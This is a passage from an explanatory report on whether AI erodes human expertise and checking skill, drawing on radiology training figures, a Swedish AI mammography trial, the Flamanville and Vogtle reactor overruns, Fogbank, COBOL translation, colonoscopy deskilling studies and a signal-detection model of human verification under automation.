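| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 1.6 |
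| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 | 1.6 |

In 2015, by comparison, 151 of 1,156 places were empty after the main round.

The forecast may still have slightly affected these figures. Students often hear about a specialty's prospects years before they choose one. A radiology trainee who wrote about Hinton for The New Republic in 2024, for example, was an undergraduate when Hinton made the forecast. Most students who started medical school in 2016 went through the match in 2020, the worst year in the table. But even then only 3% of places went unfilled, and such a small dip could have had other causes.

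The fall in applicants since 2023 is harder to dismiss. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reports that applicants on the main route fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,880 in 2024 and 1,759 in 2025, and NRMP counted 1,741 in 2026. APDR's preliminary figures show radiology applicants down 15.5% between 2023 and 2026, while applicants to all specialties fell by about 2%. The timing fits both renewed worry about AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and a return to normal after an unusually popular year. The number of applicants in 2026 was still 53% higher than in 2015.

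The surveys and the match results can both be right. Applications might have grown even more without the fear of AI, and other attractions may have outweighed that fear. One attraction was interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures inside the body. It became a separate training route in 2016, and students may have seen it as safer from automation. *Synergistic Growth in Number of Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology Matches* (Sakya, Winters and colleagues, 2020) found that the average number of students entering diagnostic radiology from one American medical school rose from 3.8 a year to 6.4 after the change.

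No study appears to have isolated the effect of Hinton's forecast on who trained. Atalay, Baird and colleagues (2022) came fairly close by asking students at one American medical school in 2017 and again in 2021 how they expected AI and other new technologies to affect each specialty. But both surveys were done after the speech, so they cannot show what students thought before it. The Canadian and British surveys are also an imperfect comparison for the American match, because students there train under different systems.

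### Why training places mattered more than applicants

The number of training places probably affected the supply of radiologists more than the number of applicants did. If 2,000 people apply for 1,176 places, several hundred can change their minds without leaving a place empty. Applicants may rank several specialties, so not all of the 2,000 were committed to radiology, but hospitals still filled every place in 2023.

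Radiology lost few trainees even in the slump of 2015. After the main round, NRMP runs a second round for unmatched applicants to fill the remaining places. Across all specialties, 1,306 places were empty after the main round that year. Hospitals put 1,193 of them into the second round and filled all but 64. If all 151 empty places in radiology had stayed empty, the year's intake would have been 13% smaller. In the worked example of a field with 1,000 seniors, a one-year cut of that size would eventually mean six or seven fewer seniors.

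The makeup of the intake changed more than its size. Graduating students from American schools (again not counting osteopathic ones) took 58% of main-route places in 2015, 68.9% in 2019 and 68.5% in 2026. Graduates of osteopathic and foreign schools took most of the rest. The American share rose after 2016, whereas it would probably have fallen if Hinton's forecast had driven away the most sought-after candidates. However, where someone went to medical school is only a rough guide to how good a radiologist they will be.

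The number of radiology training places has grown slowly. The diagnostic and interventional routes together offered 1,156 places in 2015, 1,215 in 2017 and 1,513 in 2026, a rise of 31% in 11 years. Part of that rise came from osteopathic programmes that were already training people before they joined the match around 2019. Diagnostic radiology alone offered fewer places in 2017 (1,090) than in 2015, probably because hospitals moved some of them to the new interventional route.

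Hospitals can't easily add training places when radiologists become scarce. Medicare pays for much of specialist training, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of trainees it supports at most hospitals. A hospital that wants to exceed its cap must find the money elsewhere, and it needs enough scans and senior doctors to teach the extra trainees. High pay can therefore attract applicants without producing many more radiologists. Petroleum engineering did not have this limit on how far higher pay could correct a shortage.

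The same system protected radiology from Hinton's advice. Between 2017 and 2021, American hospitals offered about 5,600 training places in diagnostic radiology, and most of the trainees who took them would have qualified by the summer of 2026. If hospitals had closed those places, there would now be several thousand fewer radiologists. The present shortage is poor evidence that the forecast reduced the supply, because the number of radiologists grew and the places stayed almost full.

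### The Swedish mammography trial

A shortage of radiologists would matter less if each scan needed fewer of them. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist generally read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the AI's findings to help them.

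*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms than they did. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier interim results showed that the scan-reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

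With 44% less reading to do, 56 readers could cover work that used to need 100. In the worked example, employers who permanently halved junior hiring would take more than 40 years to lose 44% of their seniors. So, at least in breast screening, the trial is strong evidence against the argument's fourth premise, that the need for human checks will not fall as fast as the supply of checkers.

The 44% cut does not apply to radiology as a whole. If radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans, cutting all of that reading by 44% would free about 15% of their working hours. Much of the saving in Sweden also came from dropping the second reader, and American hospitals usually have only one. AI could still make that one reader faster or eventually replace them, but the trial did not test either possibility. It measured how well AI worked with radiologists who had learned to read mammograms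 without it.

### Learning to read scans that AI has already marked

Wu worries about trainees who use AI from the beginning. If the system marks a small spot on a scan as suspicious, a trainee may look for reasons to agree, or pay less attention to the rest of the image. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss errors it does not flag, even when there is evidence against it. Experienced radiologists can compare the spot with thousands of normal and abnormal scans they have seen. A trainee has few such memories and may never build them if AI does the difficult part each time. Wu calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from the deskilling of practising doctors.

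Lower workloads could have a similar effect. If AI removes 44% of readings and trainees keep the same share of what remains, a trainee would need nearly 1.8 times as long to read the same number of scans. Double reading also lets beginners practise fairly safely, since a colleague reads the same scan independently. A hospital that drops the second reader to save money may remove a training post without noticing.

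Wu suggests that trainees interpret a scan before seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two and, where they disagree, find out which was wrong. Wu also wants trainees to study cases in which AI failed, so that they learn what kinds of mistakes to expect. AI could also help with teaching by searching thousands of a trainee's past readings for patterns of mistakes that no supervisor would have time to spot.

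Reading first without AI takes longer, so a busy department will be tempted to show trainees the AI's answer at once, particularly if it bought the system to get through more scans. This remedy is more realistic in a residency than in most junior jobs, because the hospital has agreed to teach. But it is still only a sensible proposal. Wu lists as open questions whether AI makes trainees more accurate, helps them learn faster or leaves them less able to work independently. Filling every training place therefore does not guarantee that radiologists who qualify in the 2030s will be as good at catching AI's mistakes as those in the Swedish trial.

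### How far other professions resemble radiology

Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually easy to automate, so he takes their prosperity as a sign that AI will not displace people in other jobs. But radiology is a poor guide to the prospects of junior workers elsewhere, because most of them lack a radiology trainee's protections. A law firm or software company can stop hiring beginners as soon as its managers believe a forecast like Hinton's. It receives no public money for training them, and its customers' payments seldom depend on a licensed person doing the work.

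In radiology, the forecast could reduce the intake only by discouraging students from applying, and enough still applied to fill the places. This is encouraging for any profession that can fund a fixed number of training places and keep them open through a period of pessimism. Radiology provides little evidence for or against the first premise, that firms and institutions are training fewer juniors, because hospitals never cut their intake in response to AI. Fixed places also carry a risk, since a government that believed a mistaken forecast could close thousands of them with a single decision.

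## Nuclear construction, Fogbank and COBOL: know-how that was not passed on

American hospitals kept training radiologists through ten years of predictions that nobody would need them. Reactor builders in France and the United States, the makers of the secret warhead material Fogbank, and the owners of old COBOL systems let training lapse and later needed the skills again.

### The sixteen-year gap before Flamanville 3

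EDF, the French state-controlled electricity company, started building a reactor at Civaux in April 1991. It had more nuclear capacity than it needed, and did not pour concrete for another reactor until December 2007, at Flamanville. Maintaining the existing plants kept many people employed but gave them little practice in designing and building new ones. In the worked example of a field with 1,000 seniors, 16 years without any new juniors would eventually leave about 440 seniors, some of them out of practice.

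EDF knew that skills were at risk, and preserving them was one of its reasons for building Flamanville 3. In 2006 it expected construction to cost about €3.3 billion and take 54 months. The reactor began supplying the grid in December 2024, 12 years late. *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the French state audit office, puts the total cost at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including interest and other items that EDF's first estimate left out. On a like-for-like basis, the cost of construction quadrupled.

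In 2019 EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong at Flamanville. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), based on about 70 interviews, described a general loss of skill. Experienced specialists had retired, and those who remained had not used what they knew. EDF's design offices had lost touch with industry and issued specifications that nobody could meet. A factory at Chalon-Saint-Marcel that made large reactor parts had been short of work for years, and the quality of what it made had deteriorated badly. Qualified welders were in the shortest supply.

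EDF and its suppliers discovered the loss of know-how through faulty work, sometimes years after it was done. In 2010 the reactor's manufacturer, Areva NP, found defects in 80% of the welds that attached fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and repairs lasted until 2015. In early 2017 EDF announced that welds made on steam pipes between 2013 and 2016 did not meet the required quality. It could repair about 50 of them, but eight passed through the wall of the containment building and were much harder to reach.

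Some checks had failed too. Inspectors had approved the welds on the brackets of a large crane inside the reactor building, but in 2012 many proved defective. A new company had to make replacements to a different design, which took more than a year. Folz found that inspection bodies had lost skill like everyone else, and that paperwork often distracted them from watching the manual work closely. He concluded that the many layers of checks at Flamanville had not been enough to guarantee quality. EDF therefore could not rely on its inspectors to make up for inexperienced welders.

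### How much of the overrun came from lost skill

EDF divided the increase in costs up to its 2015 estimate into four categories, which Folz called imprecise and sometimes arbitrary.

| Cause | Share of the increase in contract costs | Share of the increase in engineering costs |
|---|---|---|
| More materials and added work | 35% | 27% |
| Regulation | 12% | 20% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% |
| Mishaps and the cost of building the first of a kind | 38% | 9% |

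Lost skill is not a separate category, but the cost of bad welds would mostly come under mishaps and delay, which together make up 53% of each increase. Poor workmanship could therefore explain at most roughly that share, and probably much less, because even an experienced industry has mishaps on a new design. But a company that had built reactors more recently might also have made better estimates.

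Poor management accounts for much of the rest. EDF had barely started the detailed design when it launched the project, and it later made about 4,500 changes. Engineering work grew from a planned 5 million hours to about 22 million. The project had no full-time director until 2015. The forecast of 54 months was never realistic, since EDF had needed 98 months to get its previous reactor, Civaux 2, from first concrete to loading fuel. Flamanville 3 took 197 months to reach the same stage, which was nearly four times the forecast but about twice as long as Civaux 2.

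Regulation mattered too, and the lid of the reactor vessel shows how hard it is to separate the causes. New French rules on nuclear pressure equipment came out in 2005, but regulators and manufacturers disagreed for years about how to apply them. The lid was forged in 2006, and in 2014 tests required under the new rules found too much carbon in parts of the steel. The regulator approved the lid only for a limited time. EDF was due to shut the reactor in September 2026 for nearly a year to inspect it and replace the lid, according to Boursorama's *L'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026).

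### Builders who had kept building

Two reactors of the same design at Taishan, in China, took 110 and 113 months to build, about five years longer than planned. The pair cost about €12.4 billion at the October 2019 exchange rate, 60% more than budgeted. China had been building reactors steadily for about 20 years, and Folz says that its supply of skilled people, especially welders, had grown throughout.

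Taishan had other advantages. Its builders started nearly two years after Flamanville's and could learn from their mistakes. They had more room on the site, kept the same managers throughout, and could borrow parts from the second reactor when the first was held up. Taishan was still five years late, which suggests that the design would have caused trouble for anyone. Faster construction did not guarantee a reliable plant either, as the first Taishan reactor had to shut for a year in 2021 because of problems with its fuel.

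The American gap was longer because utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between the mid-1970s and the 2000s. Vogtle 3, where Georgia Power poured the first concrete in March 2013, was the country's first new reactor project in more than 30 years. Georgia Power and its partners expected to pay about $14 billion for Vogtle 3 and 4 and to open them in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost roughly $35 billion including financing.

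Inexperience did show at Vogtle. A factory in Louisiana delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects, and in 2021 federal inspectors found that electricians had installed safety cables too close together, so workers had to redo many of them. But the reactor model, the AP1000, was also new, its design was unfinished when work began, and its maker, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The first AP1000 in China, at Sanmen, took 113 months to build, against 124 for Vogtle 3. China's unbroken experience of building reactors saved less than a year, although Vogtle could learn from Sanmen, which had started four years earlier.

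South Korea has built reactors almost continuously since the 1970s, often repeating the same model. By the industry's own figures, the cost of building them fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. Shin Kori 1, a familiar model, took less than five years to build. Shin Kori 3, the first of a larger type, took about eight, although the builders had not stopped work in between.

Forged safety checks caused part of that delay. In 2012 and 2013 investigators discovered that suppliers had faked safety certificates for thousands of parts, and the builders of Shin Kori 3 had to replace cables that failed a proper test. South Korea had plenty of people able to inspect cables, but some of them had lied, which shows that continuous work can maintain skills without ensuring that people use them honestly.

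### What France is paying to rebuild its skills

EDF launched a plan called Excell in December 2019 to restore technical skills and quality control. In 2021 the industry set up the Université des métiers du nucléaire to coordinate its training. The Cour des comptes cites an industry estimate that nuclear companies, which need far more than welders, must recruit 100,000 people by 2033, in a workforce of 200,000. In the jobs the industry studied most closely, about half of the recruits would replace people who retire or leave.

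The recruits will need reactors to work on. Folz reported that some suppliers had refused to hire or invest enough for Flamanville because they saw no further contracts, and he recommended a stable, long-term construction programme. The French government announced six more reactors in 2022, of a revised design called EPR2. By late 2023 EDF had raised its estimate of their construction cost by 30%, to €67.4 billion in 2020 prices, and expected to open the first in 2038.

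*Le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie selon un rapport* (Deye, 2026) reports that a review in October 2026 found the EPR2 programme on track for a final investment decision by the end of the year. The following month, the audit office said that EDF might struggle to fund the programme, according to *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (World Nuclear News, 2026). A supplier deciding whether to train welders in 2026 therefore still could not be sure that there would be reactors for them to work on.

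### Fogbank, a material that nobody could make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The United States made it in the 1980s, closed the production plant in the 1990s and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

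The NNSA recognised this danger at the start and allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late, which halved that time. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the Y-12 site in Tennessee in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency had also stopped experiments in the pilot plant in 2003 to spend the money on other weapons. When it resumed them, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material.

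The agency also turned down a chance to develop a substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, and partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. Yet the NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that such confidence was often misplaced.

In March 2007 the NNSA found that its final batches of Fogbank were faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix the process by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due. The warhead was finished a year late. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The total was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected to spend on the W76 programme.

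Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American warheads, explained the cause in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The old process had used an ingredient containing an impurity. The modern process cleaned the ingredient more thoroughly and removed the impurity, which turned out to be essential. The original workers had not known it mattered. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, accepts this explanation, but outsiders cannot check the chemistry because the material is secret.

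If Los Alamos is right, Fogbank is a weaker example of lost tacit knowledge than people often suppose. A retired worker could have shown the new team how to repeat the old steps, and that might have been enough. But he could not have told them why the steps worked or warned them that cleaner ingredients would spoil the result. The new team recreated the material through scientific investigation and came to understand it better than the people who invented the process.

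The NNSA said retirements had made the job harder, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group. The Center argued that GAO's findings showed bad management rather than a national lack of technical expertise. The dispute mattered politically because supporters of a new generation of warheads had cited the lost workforce as a reason to build them. GAO's account supports both explanations. The NNSA had lost the knowledge and needed time to relearn the process, but it ran out of time because it managed the project badly.

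The NNSA could no longer make Fogbank, but it could still tell a bad batch from a good one because its specifications and tests had survived the plant's closure. The faulty material therefore did not end up in warheads. At Flamanville, where checking a weld depended more on an inspector's skill and attention, bad welds passed inspection. Written, repeatable tests protect well against the loss of experts, at least for the faults they were designed to find.

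### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that the physicists who began the Manhattan Project had expected designing the atomic bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

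MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that built a bomb later. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but both still needed years to develop a bomb. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, since a later generation would have to rediscover much of the skill.

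Slow progress in other countries is only indirect evidence, because they also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years whatever the designers know. A later generation would also know from the start that a bomb is possible. Fogbank supports a modest version of the argument, since written knowledge and past success were not enough to restart production on schedule, but capable scientists with money and a clear test of success did recover the process.

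### COBOL programs that outlasted their programmers

COBOL is a programming language designed in 1959 for business records. Banks, insurers and governments still use it to process payments and benefits, but most universities stopped teaching it and employers hired few beginners to learn it. For years this caused little trouble, because the existing programmers could make the small changes needed.

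In the spring of 2020, the pandemic forced American states to make large changes to their unemployment systems quickly. More than six million people filed new claims in one week, compared with a little over 200,000 in a normal week, and Congress created new benefits that states had to add. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

Whether a lack of COBOL programmers caused the breakdown is less clear. The historian Mar Hicks found that New Jersey's old COBOL system had coped and that the problem was the newer website where people filed claims. Florida's claims system dated from 2013 and also failed badly. However, the economist Michael Navarrete compared states and found that long delays in processing claims increased more in those that used COBOL. Credit and debit card spending in those states fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to other states,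 and he estimated the cost to the economy at $40 billion or more.

Navarrete's comparison shows that states with old systems did worse, but it does not isolate the effect of having too few people who understood them. A state that had neglected its software for decades had probably also neglected its computers, call centres and staff. More COBOL programmers would have helped with only some of these problems.

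### Reading old code with AI

AI has since made old programs much easier to understand. In 2025 Morgan Stanley said its developers had used an internal tool, built on OpenAI's models, to turn nine million lines of old code into plain-English descriptions from which they could write modern replacements. The bank said this had saved them an estimated 280,000 hours. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding tool could map and document large COBOL systems, and shares in IBM, which earns much of its money from the computers that run them, fell about 13% in a day.

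These tools can recover what a program does, because the code contains it, but they have a harder time recovering why. Nobody may have written down the reason for a strange rule in a benefits program. The rule could come from a 1987 court ruling or a programmer's mistake, and AI cannot tell which from the code. A translator who removed the rule to tidy the code might repeat the Fogbank error of removing an impurity that turned out to be essential.

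Checking a translation is easier than checking most AI output, because the old program still exists. A state can run both versions on several years of past claims and compare the payments. If the old program drops fractions of a cent, as COBOL normally does, and the new one rounds them, the totals will differ, and a reviewer who has never learned COBOL can see that something is wrong. For some parts of a program, engineers can also use formal verification, in which a computer proves that the old and new versions always give the same answer.

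Comparing the two programs' outputs on past claims can miss rules that apply only in rare cases, and matching outputs show only that the new program behaves like the old one. If the old program has been underpaying widows for 30 years, a perfect translation will go on underpaying them. Someone who knows benefits law has to notice such errors and decide which differences between the programs are improvements. AI therefore greatly reduces the need for COBOL programmers but still leaves a need for people who understand what the system is supposed to do.

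This is good evidence against training a new generation of COBOL experts just to check translations. It is weaker evidence about other work, since a newly written contract or program has no trusted older version to compare it with.

### Lost trainees and lost work

Reactor builders and Fogbank makers lost the work itself as well as the trainees. A French welder in 2000 had no new reactor to practise on, and the Fogbank plant no longer existed. When a profession hands its junior work to AI, there are still new contracts, scans and programs, so its senior members see current cases and have some chance to keep up their judgement. Customers also keep paying for the product, and nobody has to rebuild a factory before training can restart. A loss of skill caused by AI should therefore usually happen more slowly than the losses at Flamanville and cost less to repair.

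A shortage of people able to check AI work may also be harder to notice. EDF and the NNSA discovered how much they had lost when they tried to resume production and failed. If AI continues to produce the work, there may be no such restart to expose the shortage. COBOL is the closest parallel, because the programs kept working while the people who understood them retired. Many states learned how much they depended on those people only when they had to change the programs within weeks.

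## Colonoscopy: what happens to checking skill when AI does the routine detection

A hospital that uses AI to spot growths in the bowel can check whether its doctors have lost skill by switching the AI off and seeing how well they do alone, whereas the states with COBOL systems had to wait for an emergency to find out. Four Polish clinics did roughly this in the winter of 2021–22, and their doctors found fewer growths than they had before the clinics introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors only in this study.

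In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI analyses the video and draws a box around each possible growth it detects. The doctor has to decide whether each box contains a growth and notice any growths the AI misses.

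### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 doctors at the four clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years. The clinics installed the AI in November and December 2021 for a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after it arrived. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it.

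Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, and only four of the doctors improved. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The rate fell at all four clinics, but mostly at the two that had started with the highest rates. One dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% and another from 29.4% to 21.0%, while the other two fell by about one and four percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. But advanced adenomas are too rare for a study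 of this size to rule out a substantial change.

### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter might have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The study had no records of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to test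 this.

The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, which should mean fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, which should mean more. After adjusting for both, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma after AI was introduced. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and patients with a history of adenomas are much more likely to have another. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that some differences between the two groups probably remained. She adds that the doctors' overall detection rate, 25.7%, was well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who find more adenomas.

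On days with AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI arrived. This is also puzzling, because in an earlier randomised trial the same system had raised detection by about a fifth. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost. Or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the rate would have fallen with or without AI.

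Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for growths, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start again the next day, without the retraining needed by one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like.

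The journal published several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall to the camera. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Their explanation is possible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could settle the question.

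If the fall was real, AI may also help less than trials suggest. Randomised trials have found that it raises the detection rate by about eight points, but some of the doctors working without AI in those trials may have been used to having it. In Poland, AI appears to add three points compared with the same doctors' work on AI-off days, but to subtract three compared with their work before the AI arrived. Zhou replies that nobody can tell how much this affected earlier trials without checking whether their doctors had already been using AI.

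### Later studies of experienced doctors

A Norwegian trial tested the same question with more patients and found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after stopping.

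The two results conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors. It also leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to the smallest adenomas. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest some may have been reluctant to use it, and doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it.

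Timing may also matter. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues tested them, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. A temporary decline would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. But in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that the doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggested that the AI was distracting doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small (31 and 16 cancers) and that most of these cancers were too large for AI to make a difference,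 so the two groups of patients had probably differed. The doctors' three years of extra experience could also have hidden some deskilling.

The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in experienced doctors is therefore weak. It is more plausible that doctors who use AI regularly do worse on days without it, but that conclusion depends on one study whose result has several other possible explanations.

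### Trainees who learn with AI

Wu's fear that trainees who always have AI may never learn the skill applies to colonoscopy too. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that trainees would wait for the AI to mark something instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. The AI can't mark a growth hidden behind a fold unless the doctor brings it into view.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials covering 3,158 patients. With AI, trainees and other less experienced doctors found adenomas in about seven more patients per 100. But none of the trials tested the doctors later without AI, so they show only that AI helps doctors while they are using it.

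One small study did test trainees afterwards, and its result goes against the fear that training with AI weakens detection skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the AI's frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

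This result is less firm than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the study compared only six doctors. They had various mentors and were not randomly assigned to train with AI. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one unusually good or bad doctor in a group of three could account for a five-point gap.

The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, the improvement between the first and last phases disappeared. Those phases were about 17 months apart, so doctors who were still learning might have improved without AI, and the lack of improvement could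 mean that AI had slowed their learning. But earlier research found that trainees' detection rates stop rising after about 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

There is no good evidence so far that training with AI prevents doctors from learning to find adenomas, but nobody has tested this well. The question matters because detection rates rarely improve after training. The AI-trained doctors in Orzeszko and colleagues' study had also each done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Their results are reassuring for hospitals that add AI to full training, but they don't show what would happen if hospitals used AI as a reason to train doctors less.

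### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

A detection rate counts only the adenomas that doctors found, so a lower rate could mean that doctors missed more or that their patients had fewer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how much checking skill an organisation keeps as its automated checker improves, using a measure that avoids this problem. Its main example is a software company whose staff review changes to a program with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails.

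The measure depends on two rates. Detection is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that he flags by mistake. Detection alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, so a reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work has a d′ of 1.645. To catch 90% of errors with the same false-alarm rate, the reviewer would need a d′ of 2.93. Someone who flags work at random has a d′ of zero.

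If people and the automated checker provide independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up:

total d′² = what anyone could notice + trained human skill + automated checker

In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers skilled. It can keep some routine work for them to practise on, which is slower than automating it, or pay for separate training. It bears the full loss from every missed error, so it has no incentive to be careless. The checker is not working 20% of the time, in long spells. The table shows what happens when each of three checkers fails after a long period of working normally. The false-alarm rate is always 5%.

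| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with invented settings, not from measurements of real reviewers. The simulation shows how a sensible organisation could end up with staff who are nearly helpless when the checker fails. One more unit of human skill (measured in d′²) would raise detection by only about 0.2 percentage points with the best checker running, but by about 16 points at the start of a failure. Because the checker works most of the time, the organisation does not find the extra skill worth paying for.

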